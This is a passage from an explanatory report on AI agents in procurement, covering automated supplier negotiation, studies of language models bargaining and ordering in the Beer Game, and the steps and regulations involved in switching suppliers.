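Maersk uses its chatbot mainly for inland transport, where there is too little traffic to justify an auction. It chooses a carrier for a region in advance, and the chatbot negotiates when Maersk needs a truck. No published figure separates the chatbot's savings from those of the auctions. Maersk also has a financial interest in the technology, since its investment arm put money into Pactum in 2022, according to *Can AI Negotiate The Best Freight Rates* (Pulley, 2022). Pactum's case study *a top 5 global logistics company achieves 29% lower trucking route rates* claims a much larger saving for a customer it doesn't name. The 29% is measured against "existing rates", and trucking prices can change a lot within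 months, so part of the saving could be due to a fall in the market.

Use has spread since then, but the newer sources contain few verifiable results. Pactum says that more than 50 large companies run $55 billion of spending through its software, and that the industrial group Honeywell has completed over 2,500 negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%. When Pactum (2026) announced a joint presentation with the drug maker AstraZeneca, it gave no savings figure. In *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, Revilla and Saenz (2025) report that Vodafone made significant savings on maintenance contracts, but they don't give a figure either. They add that Walmart lets AI settle some replenishment terms without human approval, while at Maersk a person approves the final deal. Gartner found that few procurement chiefs see very high value from AI in purchasing costs, which suggests that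 the published successes are not typical.

### How suppliers treated an early chatbot

*AI and Procurement* (Cui, Li and Zhang, 2022) describes a field experiment run before language models could bargain. It tested whether suppliers quote a different price to a machine than to a person, which the company reports don't cover. The researchers worked with a Chinese retailer that bought car accessories on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale platform. The retailer used the platform's chat system to ask just under 4,000 wholesalers for a price. Some wholesalers heard from a man, some from a woman and some from a chatbot.

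When the chatbot only asked for a price, it received an average discount of 18.01%, compared with 19.15% for women and 20.96% for men. In a second condition, the wholesalers also got a message saying that an algorithm was comparing suppliers and would choose based on the lowest market price. The chatbot's average discount then rose to 22.57%, compared with 18.76% for women and 21.04% for men.

Cui attributes the first result to distrust of machines. Wholesalers assumed a chatbot that only repeated a question knew nothing about the market, couldn't make a decision, and wasn't worth building a relationship with. Quoting a high price to such a buyer seems safe. But once wholesalers knew that an algorithm was comparing their offers, a high quote could lose them the order.

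The discounts that human buyers obtained hardly changed between the two conditions, while the chatbot's rose by more than 4.5 percentage points. Wholesalers probably assumed that a person would compare prices but needed to be told that the chatbot would. Dislike of dealing with a machine is less likely to be the main reason, because one sentence about an algorithm would probably not have overcome it.

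The experiment measured first quotes, not the prices after bargaining. Suppliers have also become used to capable AI since then, so the penalty for using a plain chatbot may have shrunk or disappeared. But the practical advice is still easy to follow. If the pump maker's software asks Supplier A for a price, it should mention that it is also asking other suppliers, if that is true.

### When language models negotiate with each other

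When suppliers also use AI, two models bargain with each other. Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 such negotiations. In each one, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Demand averages either 80 units or 40, and only the buyer is told which. The two agents exchange messages and offers for up to ten rounds, and each offer consists of a quantity and a total payment.

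The two sides negotiate a quantity, which determines their total profit, and a payment, which determines how they split it. If the buyer were certain to sell 80 units, they could make $2,400 together, and a payment of $3,600 would give them $1,200 each. An agent can therefore fail by agreeing on a poor quantity, which leaves less profit for both sides, or by accepting a payment that gives most of the profit to the other side.

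In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained against a copy of itself. The models reached agreement in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the possible profit before accounting for time. But they were slow, taking 2.98 rounds on average, when perfectly rational negotiators would in theory need 1.25.

Liang and Xu measured the effect of delay by giving each side a discount factor, the share of a deal's value that remains after one more round. At 0.9, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first. By this measure, the two sides lost between 21% and 34% of the possible profit to delay, depending on the discount factors. This is a stress test rather than an estimate of what a company would lose, because a round between two models takes seconds. In Walmart's pilot, the old contract could stay in force while the supplier considered its answer, so a slow negotiation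 did little harm. Delay matters more when a production line is waiting for parts.

A more practical concern is that some agents made or accepted loss-making deals, although all were instructed to reject them. The weakest models, one from each company, did so in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the strongest. Most of the failures came from two older models that do not reason before they answer, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does reason, was also in the weakest group but failed in only 2.9% of cases.

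In about four-fifths of the bad deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. The buyer's calculation is harder because it must estimate sales under uncertain demand, while the seller only compares the payment with its costs. Ordinary code can do both calculations. A rule that rejects any price above $4.00 would protect the pump maker from this mistake, whichever model it used.

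Liang and Xu left out the approval steps, cost databases and escalation rules that surround such agents in practice, to see how the models behave on their own. The 19.2% is therefore closer to the share of deals that a company with a weak model would need to catch with its checks than to the share of bad contracts it would sign.

### The choice of model and instructions

Liang and Xu also found that the choice of AI vendor affects how the buyer and seller split the profit. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer received on average 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. These differences remained when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language can't fully explain them.

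These averages don't predict the results when models from different companies negotiate. As a buyer, GPT-5.2 got 38% of the profit against a copy of itself but 55% against the other two companies' best models. Gemini 3 Pro did best in mixed pairs, with 67% as buyer and 48% as seller, while Qwen3-Max got only 27% as seller. Gemini got 79% when buying from Qwen, and Qwen got 61% when buying from Gemini, a difference of about $18,000 on a contract with $100,000 of profit to share.

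The transcripts partly explain this. Gemini 3 Pro tended to open by claiming 82% to 92% of the profit, whereas Qwen3-Max as seller usually added a margin to its costs and responded passively. All three companies have since released newer models, so the exact shares will have changed. To predict how its agent will do, a company should test it against the models its suppliers are likely to use, although it may have to guess which those are.

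One line in the agents' instructions, which stated how much delay would cost each side, affected the split of profit more than the choice of model did. The buyer got 40% of the profit when delay hurt the buyer most and 71% when it hurt the seller most. A company sets this number for its own agent and doesn't have to use the true one. For five of the nine models, a buyer whose company could easily afford to wait did better, on average, if its instructions made it look less patient than it was. Most human negotiators would try the opposite, so a company would have to find the best setting by experiment.

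Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods instead of invented ones. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received $100 and let a Claude agent buy and sell personal belongings for them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and nobody approved a deal before it became final. Anthropic notes that it doesn't think companies should deploy agents this way.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, it secretly gave some people the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

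The people represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, did not notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, compared with 4.05 for Opus. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results from Haiku. The sums were small and the participants were colleagues, so professional sellers might pay closer attention. Still, a small supplier with a cheap agent could lose a few percent on every contract without noticing, because it would have no other deal for comparison.

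Instructions about style made little difference in this market. Employees who told their agents to bargain hard didn't sell for significantly more after Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices, and they didn't buy for less. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) found larger effects in a competition where people wrote the instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent in the early version of the study ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in the results came from the instructions. The later, published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

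Friendly agents reached more deals but got less out of them than other agents did, while assertive agents got more. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that opponents routinely walked away from an agent told that only winning mattered. Before each negotiation, the best all-round agent set its priorities and walk-away price, considered what the other side might want, and chose a strategy. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed.

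The results of the two experiments may be compatible, because Anthropic's employees mostly gave brief wishes about tone, while the competitors wrote and tested whole strategies. The winning agent's preparation also resembles what Walmart's buyers did by hand when they wrote their scenarios. The pump maker would probably gain more from deciding in advance what it can offer Supplier A than from telling the agent to be tough.

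Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that friendliness may matter less when one side is much stronger, because a party with poor alternatives may keep negotiating however badly the other side treats it. Many small suppliers are in that position when they negotiate with a very large buyer.

### New value or money from suppliers

A buyer's saving can be new value or money that the supplier used to keep. It is some of each when Supplier A accepts $3.92 a seal and is paid 20 days sooner. The pump maker saves $8,000 a year on the price and pays about $1,300 more in interest, so it gains $6,700. Suppose Supplier A is a smaller company and borrows at 12%. Faster payment is then worth about $2,600 to it, but it gives up $8,000 on the price, so it loses $5,400. Only $1,300 of the pump maker's gain is new value, and the other $5,400 comes from Supplier A.

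At $3.98 a seal with the same faster payment, the pump maker would gain about $700 and Supplier A about $600. The combined gain is $1,300 at either price because it comes from the difference in borrowing costs. A purchasing department that judges its software by savings would still prefer $3.92. Supplier A might accept the lower price to avoid losing the contract to Supplier B.

Longer payment terms, by contrast, can leave the two companies worse off overall. If the pump maker paid Supplier A 20 days later at the same price, it would gain about $1,300 and Supplier A would lose about $2,600, yet the pump maker could report an improvement. Honeywell's 10% better payment terms and Walmart's longer ones may include such losses, unless the suppliers got something valuable in return.

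In return, Walmart could give up its right to end a contract immediately and promise 30, 60 or 90 days' notice, and it offered some suppliers a chance to sell it more. Promising notice is a small concession for Walmart if it doesn't plan to leave, while a small supplier could use the notice to plan staffing or obtain a loan. This kind of trade can create value even when the price falls. Maersk's arrangement with truckers may also create value. FreightWaves' *Pactum using AI to revolutionize shipping contract negotiations* quotes Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand, who says the software books trucks while the ships are still at sea, so truckers get guaranteed work and Maersk avoids a last-minute search.

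Discounts for early payment are harder to judge. Pactum's *a Fortune 50 retailer achieves 1.5% savings through early payment discounts* describes an unnamed customer whose entire reported saving came from such a discount. If a supplier gives up 1.5% to receive its money 30 days sooner, it is in effect borrowing at about 18% a year. That helps a supplier whose bank would charge more or refuse to lend, but it is expensive for a healthy company. Walmart tells suppliers in a separate early-payment programme that the accepted discounts often cost less than short-term borrowing. Suppliers in that programme name their own rate and choose the invoices, so they are better protected than suppliers whose largest customer asks them to agree to a discount.

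Suppliers who have used the chatbots mostly say they like them. In Walmart's pilot, 83% of the suppliers interviewed called the system easy to use and liked being able to make a counter-offer, though MIT Sloan Management Review gives 67% for ease of use and 83% for counter-offers. About three-quarters preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, according to Fox Business. But the pilot's interviews left out the roughly one in three suppliers who had not reached a deal. Many suppliers had never been able to negotiate with Walmart before, so even a modest opportunity was an improvement. Project Deal also showed that people can be satisfied with a deal in which they did measurably worse.

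Automated negotiation probably creates some value, because it makes useful trades possible in contracts that nobody had time to discuss. But the gains that companies report are price cuts, which mostly transfer money from the supplier to the buyer. Separating the value created from the money transferred would require knowing what suppliers earned on these contracts before and after the negotiation, which neither Walmart nor Maersk has published. A supplier that loses on a deal may also try to recover the money later through a higher price at renewal or slower service, and the savings a buyer calculates at signing don't account for either.

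## How reliable AI agents are at repeated ordering

Once the pump maker and Supplier A have agreed on terms, the pump maker has to decide each week how many seals to order. This is an obvious decision to automate because one mistaken order is cheap to fix, but it recurs about 50 times a year, and each order changes the stock on hand for the next one. The orders are also the demand that Supplier A has to plan for. Researchers often test AI agents on this kind of ordering with a simulation called the Beer Game.

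### The Beer Game and the bullwhip effect

Management schools have used the Beer Game since the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player ships what they can to the firm below and orders more from the firm above. Deliveries typically take two weeks. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer knows how much beer customers are buying. Each firm pays for the stock it holds and for orders it can't yet fill. In the standard version, customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight after that.

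A single small change in demand is often enough to cause large swings in orders further up the supply chain, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. The retailer orders a little more than it needs, the wholesaler mistakes the larger order for a trend and adds some more, and the factory gets huge orders followed by almost none.

Suppose the pump maker uses 2,000 seals a week and wants four weeks' supply in stock or on order. If its sales rise by 10%, it needs 2,200 seals for the week and 800 more for its reserve, so it orders 3,000. Supplier A, which plans its rubber purchases the same way, sees demand rise by 1,000 seals and orders rubber for 7,000. A week later the pump maker's order drops to 2,200, and Supplier A has so much rubber on the way that it orders none. Both companies calculated correctly, but each assumed that demand would stay at the level of its latest order.

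People make the swings worse by forgetting about goods already on the way. A buyer who is short of seals orders more, is still short the next week because nothing has arrived, and orders more again. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) summarises a 2006 experiment by Croson and Donohue in which showing players the stock levels along the chain reduced the bullwhip effect but didn't remove it.

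### Average cost and the spread between runs

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to AI agents and ran the game 30 times with each model. In a 20-week game, their best set-up had average costs of $652, 80% less than the $3,207 for student teams at Georgia Tech. It used a small Qwen model, gave every agent data on what customers were currently buying, and capped what each agent could spend.

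Four of the eleven student teams ran up costs of more than $4,700, so the students' average overstates what most teams spent. The median team spent $1,735. The best AI set-up spent 62% less than that, and also less than the best student team, which spent $696. GPT-5 mini without any help ran up costs of $2,142, which is 33% below the students' average but 23% above the median team.

In a longer game of 25 weeks, GPT-5 mini's average cost was $3,927, but its worst run cost $8,644. Customer demand, instructions and rules were the same in every run, so only the model's own answers differed. The standard deviation, a measure of how far runs typically fall from the average, was 45% of the average for GPT-5 mini, 52% for Llama 4 Maverick and 26% for Qwen-3 4B. A company that tried GPT-5 mini once and got a cheap run would have learned little about what the next run would cost.

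The student teams varied even more, from $1,583 to $14,755 over 25 weeks, but each team was made up of different people. A company can learn its buyer's habits and correct them, whereas the same model with the same instructions may order sensibly in one run and erratically in the next.

### How inconsistency grows along the chain

Long and colleagues call this problem "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a firm's orders swing from week to week within one game. Agent bullwhip concerns how much its order for the same week differs between repeated games. For firm *k* in week *t*, they calculate

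Ψ = variance of firm *k*'s order across runs ÷ variance of the order across runs at the firm below it

A value above 1 means the inconsistency grows as orders move up the chain. Suppose the pump maker, Supplier A and Supplier A's rubber supplier all use AI agents, and someone replays the same week three times. The table shows each company's order in seals, or in material for that many seals.

| | Pump maker | Supplier A | Rubber maker |
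|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1,900 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Run 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Run 3 | 2,100 | 2,400 | 2,800 |
| Average | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Variance | 10,000 | 160,000 | 640,000 |

The variance of orders grows 16-fold at Supplier A (Ψ = 16) and 4-fold at the rubber maker (Ψ = 4), which makes 64-fold over the two steps. The average order is 2,000 at every company, so a test that looked only at averages would not detect the increase.

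The researchers saw this pattern with Qwen-3 4B. The retailer's orders barely differed between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's differed widely. The differences also grew over time, since an order that is too large leaves a surplus, which changes the starting stock for the next decision. Orders still differed between runs when the researchers held customer demand constant at four cases a week, so changes in demand can't have been the only cause.

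They also derived how fast the inconsistency grows in a simplified model. Each firm forecasts demand by giving a weight λ to the latest order it received and 1 − λ to its previous forecast. It then orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, to θ times the forecast. At each step up the chain, the variance grows by a factor of at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If only the retailer's agent is inconsistent, the variance of the factory's orders is at least 2.6³ (about 18) times the variance of the retailer's orders. The model allows negative orders, which a real supplier would not accept, so it illustrates the mechanism and doesn't predict actual orders.

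### Voting, spending caps and further training

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers for every order. The runs still differed widely and included extreme orders. Using the median answer instead didn't help either.

They attribute this to the model's lack of a stable ordering policy. It overreacts to unfilled orders and neglects goods in transit, and a vote among answers that share these errors reproduces them. This explains the poor orders but doesn't fully explain why they still varied between runs, since an error shared by every run would make the runs alike. The model is probably often about equally likely to choose any of several quantities, so the winner changes from vote to vote. The supply chain then amplifies the remaining differences.

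A spending cap worked much better. The simulation gave each agent a fixed budget and blocked orders that exceeded it. In the 20-week game, the cap cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. It cut costs by only 3% for Qwen, which placed fewer panic orders even without a cap. Qwen-3 4B benefited much more from a cap over 25 weeks, when errors had more time to build up.

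| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| With a spending cap | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| After further training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

The researchers set the 25-week cap at twice total customer demand, which they knew in advance. A real company has to estimate demand, and an annual limit may be too loose to catch a single bad order. If the pump maker set its annual limit at $800,000, twice its yearly spending on seals, an agent could order 50,000 seals in one week without coming near it. A limit of 4,000 seals per weekly order would be more useful, because one mistake could then add at most 2,000 unneeded seals, or a week's supply. An upper limit doesn't help when an agent orders too few seals, so the pump maker also needs an alarm that goes off when stock and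 incoming deliveries together fall below a set level.

Further training gave the best results. The researchers had Qwen-3 4B play many games with random demand. For each order, they added up the firm's costs from that week to the end of the game and compared the total with the same firm's total from the same week in parallel games. Training then made the decisions that led to lower costs more likely. Rewarding each firm for keeping its own later costs low worked better than rewarding the agents for low costs across the whole chain, as long as a single shared model learned from all four positions. After training, no order reached 100 cases, even without a cap, though 100 is still a high limit when customers buy eight a week.

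The researchers then trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone. The extreme orders remained, and average costs were higher than with no training. Since the successful method also based rewards on each firm's own costs, the benefit probably came from learning all four roles in one model. This limits the method's use in practice. The pump maker could train its own agent in a simulated chain, but it normally couldn't train Supplier A's agent or see Supplier A's costs, whereas it can impose a spending cap without asking anyone.

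### Stronger models and shared information

Newer models order much better than older ones. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut the chain's costs by 70% in the 20-week game. But larger models still have the same problems, in weaker form. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran the game 32 times per set-up with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and two models that reason less. Customer demand varied randomly between zero and eight cases, and the agents knew this, so they had little reason to mistake one large order for a trend.

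The bullwhip effect appeared anyway. The researchers also estimated how each agent's orders responded to stock on the shelf and to goods in transit. A sensible buyer treats 1,000 seals arriving next week much like 1,000 seals in the warehouse, but all the models gave too little weight to goods in transit. Their orders still varied less than people's. The median variance of orders was 12 to 14 in chains run entirely by GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1, compared with 20 and 31 in two experiments with human players.

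When Jiang and colleagues gave the stronger model to only one firm, either the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory, that firm's costs fell but the supply chain's total costs rose. The upgraded agent responded more cleverly to the distorted orders it received, but this raised other firms' costs. Upgrading only the retailer, which sees real demand, worked somewhat better.

Sharing information reduced these problems, although the two studies differ on which information helped. Jiang and colleagues showed every agent the other firms' stock and unfilled orders, which made orders steadier in all their set-ups. Long and colleagues found that data on stock and goods in transit helped little and often made the swings worse, while telling agents the current week's customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%. The results may differ because the demand patterns did. Agents that already know the range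 of demand can use stock data to coordinate, but agents facing an unexplained jump mainly need to know what customers are buying. The pump maker could therefore start by sending Supplier A its weekly use of seals with each order.

### When an ordinary formula orders better

Companies reordered goods by formula long before language models existed, so an agent should have to beat both a formula and a student team. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared agents with a formula on 1,320 simulated ordering problems, some based on real clothing sales. The formula estimates demand from all past sales and orders enough to reach a target stock level. They scored each by its profit as a share of what a company would earn if it met all demand and never had stock left over.

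The formula scored 0.445 on average, and the language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.494. The model scored 0.538 when it received the formula's recommendation and could override it. Results differed widely between situations. When demand was steady and delivery times were fixed, the formula scored 0.80 and the model 0.65, because the model sometimes treated random variation as a trend. When delivery times varied and a quarter of the orders never arrived, the formula scored 0.15 and the model 0.35, because the formula kept counting lost orders as goods on the way, while the model could infer that they weren't coming.

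The model also responded too little to the relative costs of running out and overstocking. When a missed sale cost as much as holding an unsold item for one period, the model had stock left over in 74% of periods. When a missed sale cost 19 times as much, that rose only to 76%, while under the formula it rose from 47% to 60%. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will adjust its orders properly when told that running out of seals would stop the production line.

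The pump maker uses seals at a steady rate, so the formula should probably set the normal order quantity. The language model can read Supplier A's emails and detect that a shipment is late or that a customer has announced a large order. The best design in the experiment when delivery times were fixed worked much like this. The model supplied the forecast, and the formula calculated the order.

Baek and colleagues also had 69 people play three of these problems. When participants saw the recommendations of both the formula and the model and decided each order themselves, they scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the same system without a person. When the model placed the orders and people could only give it general guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464. People helped partly by spotting lost orders the model had missed. But participants managed one product at a time, and a buyer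 responsible for thousands of parts couldn't give each order the same attention.

### Autonomy at different points in the chain

Trumpler and colleagues used the Beer Game to test how an agent's autonomy affects costs. They scored each agent on the share of tasks it set for itself and the share it finished without consulting a person. If the two shares have equal weight, an agent that sets 6 of its 10 tasks itself and consults someone on 2 of the 10 scores (0.6 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.7.

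The researchers ran 240 ten-week games. In each game, one firm's agent got one of five instructions, ranging from leaving every decision to the user to working entirely alone, while the other three firms' agents had a middle setting. Raising the agent's autonomy score from 0 to 1 was associated with €211 lower costs for the distributor and €68 higher costs for the retailer. The estimates for the factory and the wholesaler were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers suggest that firms far from the customer face more uncertainty and gain from an agent that plans ahead, while a retailer's agent may overreact to the demand it sees directly.

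This is weak evidence for giving a company near the final customer, such as the pump maker, less autonomous agents. The simulated user approved every request, so asking for approval never stopped a bad order. The instructions may only have changed how the agents thought about their orders. The agents also played the game poorly. Their goal was to meet at least 95% of demand, but the retailers met only 29% on average. A competent agent might respond differently to autonomy.

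### From simulations to real suppliers

The models in these experiments were mostly small, and much stronger ones have since come out, so the exact costs are already out of date. The causes of the swings will probably last longer, since deliveries will still take time, suppliers will still see orders instead of final demand, and models will still give varying answers. The Beer Game also leaves out much of what a buyer deals with. It has one product, no price changes, no defective goods and no way to ask the supplier where a shipment is. In Long and colleagues' version every firm uses an AI agent, whereas the pump maker's agent may deal with an experienced salesperson who queries an odd order.

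Broader simulations include more of these complications. *MerchantBench* had eight language models run an online shop for 365 simulated days. The simulation used product data from almost 99,000 real listings and included events that disrupted supply. The best set-up ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated vending-machine business with dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries. Each model's main score is an average of five runs, which is too few to measure rare failures well. If one run in 30 goes badly wrong, there is about an 84% chance that none of the five runs will include such a failure.

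Published accounts of agents ordering from real suppliers don't always include enough data to calculate an error rate. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines whose agents decided what to stock, when to order and which suppliers to use. The machines sold more than $14,000 of goods, but none of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff stepped in regularly. The company describes individual failures in detail but doesn't give the share of orders that were wrong. The agents ran on 2025 models, and many customers were trying to trick them, which made the test harder than reordering parts from an approved supplier.

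A company can measure an agent's error rate before letting it place orders. The pump maker could have the agent propose quantities for all its parts while a buyer still places the orders, then count the proposals that would have caused a shortage or a large surplus. If 300 independent proposals contained no such error, the company could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. Proposals from the same week aren't fully independent, because one wrong sales forecast can make them all wrong, so the trial should run for several months. It should also include at least one late delivery.

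## What changing a supplier involves and how it goes wrong

Moving the seal business to Supplier B takes months, much longer than placing a weekly order with Supplier A, and involves engineers, auditors, toolmakers and sometimes a regulator.

### The steps of a switch

The pump maker first asks Supplier B for samples. It measures them, checks the rubber, and runs them on a test bench in the liquid the pump will handle, at its operating temperature. Rubber ages slowly, so engineers usually test it at a higher temperature and use the result to estimate how long it would last in normal use. A supplier that wants the business may also have its best operator make 20 sample seals with great care, and these may be better than the 100,000 it would make in a year.

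An auditor therefore visits the factory to see how Supplier B mixes and cures its rubber, how it measures finished seals, what it does with rejects and where it buys its materials.

Supplier B also needs a mould to make the seal. If the pump maker owns the one at Supplier A, it could send that mould to Supplier B instead of buying another. But Supplier A couldn't then make any more seals, so the pump maker would lose its fallback before Supplier B had delivered anything. Buying a second mould costs more but keeps both suppliers available.

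Other people may have to agree to the change. A chemical company that approved the pump with Supplier A's seal may want to see test results for the new seal, and for some products the change needs a regulator's permission.

The pump maker then buys from both firms for a while or builds up a stock of Supplier A's seals in case Supplier B is late. Supplier B's deliveries rise in stages, perhaps from a few hundred seals a week to the full 2,000. New faults can appear at each stage, because higher volumes bring in a second shift, another press and new batches of rubber. If the pump maker records which pumps contain which seals, it can limit a recall to the first few thousand pumps.

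The last step is leaving Supplier A. The pump maker gives notice, settles the orders in progress, recovers its drawings and mould, and finds someone to make spare seals for older pumps. Supplier A may also have legal rights to notice or compensation.

### Medical devices, medicines, cars and aircraft

In regulated industries, the same steps need more evidence and approval from more people. Since 2 February 2026, American makers of medical devices have had to follow a rule built on the international quality standard ISO 13485, as the US Food and Drug Administration's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) explains. Under the standard, a company must check the goods it buys, and MedDeviceGuide's *Supplier Quality Management Medical Devices Guide* notes that the extent of the checks depends on the product's risk and the supplier's evaluation results.

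The device maker is responsible for its suppliers. FDA instructs investigators in its inspection manual to look at both purchasing and change control. It rarely inspects component makers, and when it finds a problem at one, it raises the problem with the device maker.

The riskiest medical devices, such as many implants, need FDA approval before sale. For these, FDA's *30-Day Notices, 135-Day Premarket Approval (PMA) Supplements and 75-Day Humanitarian Device Exemption* sets out what a company must file when it changes a supplier. The rule for approved medicines, eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, sorts changes by how much they could harm the product's quality.

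| Product | Kind of change | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk device | New supplier of a material that isn't critical | Mention it in the annual report |
| High-risk device | New supplier of a critical material, same specification | Send FDA a 30-day notice |
| High-risk device | New supplier of a critical component, different specification | File a supplement, which may be the 180-day kind |
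| Medicine | Minimal potential for harm | Describe it in the annual report |
| Medicine | Moderate potential for harm | Notify FDA at least 30 days before distribution |
| Medicine | Substantial potential for harm | Get FDA's approval before distribution |

The manufacturer itself decides whether a material is critical to a device. If Supplier B's seal went into an implanted pump, that decision could determine whether the manufacturer lists the change in its annual report or files a formal notice. Software that compares only prices and delivery records would not account for this. A medicine maker must assess the effects of a manufacturing change before distributing the product, even when the change is small enough for the annual report.

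Carmakers use the production part approval process (PPAP), a private standard from the Automotive Industry Action Group, to guard against samples that are better than a supplier's usual output. The supplier must make the parts with its normal tools, materials and operators, in a run of one to eight hours that yields at least 300 consecutive parts, unless the customer agrees otherwise. It then submits or keeps up to 18 kinds of evidence, including drawings, material tests, an analysis of possible failures, and a study of how much the parts vary.

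The study of variation uses a capability index:

index = distance from the average to the nearer limit ÷ (3 × standard deviation)

An index above 1.67 normally passes, one below 1.33 fails, and anything in between needs a discussion with the customer. Suppose a seal must be between 2.90 and 3.10 mm thick, and Supplier B's seals average 3.02 mm with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm. The average is 0.08 mm from the nearer limit, and three standard deviations are 0.06 mm, so the index is 0.08 ÷ 0.06, or 1.33. Supplier B only just avoids failing, even though every seal in the trial may have been within the limits. If it adjusted the process to average 3.00 mm, the index would rise to 1.67.

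A trial of 300 parts can still miss rare faults. If one seal in 1,000 has a weak spot, there is about a 74% chance that none of the 300 will have one, even though a year's supply would contain around 100 weak seals. PPAP also covers changes further down the supply chain. A firm that makes coolant pumps for cars must tell the carmaker before it changes its seal supplier, and the carmaker can ask for new evidence.

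Aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers use AS9100, a quality standard for aviation, space and defence. It requires a company to keep a register of what each supplier may supply, and to define who has the authority to approve a supplier or change its status. A company that let an agent add Supplier B to the register would have to show an auditor where the agent's authority came from. A companion standard, AS9102, calls for a first article inspection, in which the manufacturer checks an early production part against every requirement on the drawing. When the source of manufacture changes, the manufacturer must repeat the inspection for whatever the change affects.

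### How the time horizon changes the answer

For the pump maker, the savings from Supplier B's lower price have to cover the cost of switching. Tests, the audit, the mould and double stock cost $35,000. There is also a 5% chance that Supplier B's seals have a defect that would cost $600,000 in repairs and compensation, which is an expected cost of $30,000. The risk of a defect from Supplier A is treated as negligible because it has made the seal for years.

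| | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on price | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Qualification and double stock | −$35,000 | −$35,000 |
| Average cost of a defect | −$30,000 | −$30,000 |
| Average result | −$25,000 | $55,000 |

The switch breaks even after about 20 months, so an AI that works from this year's budget will recommend staying with Supplier A, while one that works from a three-year plan will recommend switching to Supplier B. Whoever sets the time horizon, or leaves the software's default in place, largely makes the decision.

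The year in the table starts on the first day of full supply by Supplier B. If it started when the pump maker decided to switch, and qualification took six months, only $20,000 of savings would fall within the year and the average loss would grow to $45,000.

The averages also combine two very different outcomes. Over three years, the pump maker has a 95% chance of gaining $85,000 and a 5% chance of losing $515,000. A large company that makes hundreds of such switches can reasonably go by the average, but a small one that would go bankrupt if it lost $515,000 may prefer to pay more for its seals.

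The table also assumes the defect is a single hidden weakness, such as a poor rubber compound, that Supplier B's seals either have or don't have. If there is instead a new 5% chance of a defect each year, perhaps because Supplier B keeps changing its materials, the average cost over three years is $90,000 and the switch loses $5,000. The AI needs information about which kind of risk applies, and a quote won't contain it.

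The table also leaves out the cost of late deliveries. Supplier B would deliver 24,000 more seals late over three years, so the $55,000 gain disappears if each late seal costs more than about $2.29. In the earlier comparison, which covered only price and punctuality, the break-even cost was $5 per late seal.

### KFC's change of distributor in 2018

In February 2018, KFC changed the company that delivered food to its British restaurants, and most of them ran out of chicken. AI played no part in the decision. KFC had declined to renew its contract with Bidvest Logistics, a food specialist, and replaced it with two firms. DHL would run the warehouse and the lorries, while QSL would plan demand, manage stock and supply the software, according to Davies, in *Cupid's arrow wasn't firing for us*. The choice looked sensible because QSL had worked with KFC in Germany for seven years and DHL was the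 largest logistics company in the world.

The new partners took over on 14 February. Deliveries were slow or incomplete from the start, and two days later KFC had to close most of its UK restaurants (Rozemeijer and Wynstra, 2020, *KFC UK*). Davies puts the number closed on Monday 19 February at about 575, while Meat+Poultry's *UK chicken shortage weighs on Yum! Brands Q1* puts it at more than 800 out of 900. By that Friday, over 90% of the restaurants were open again.

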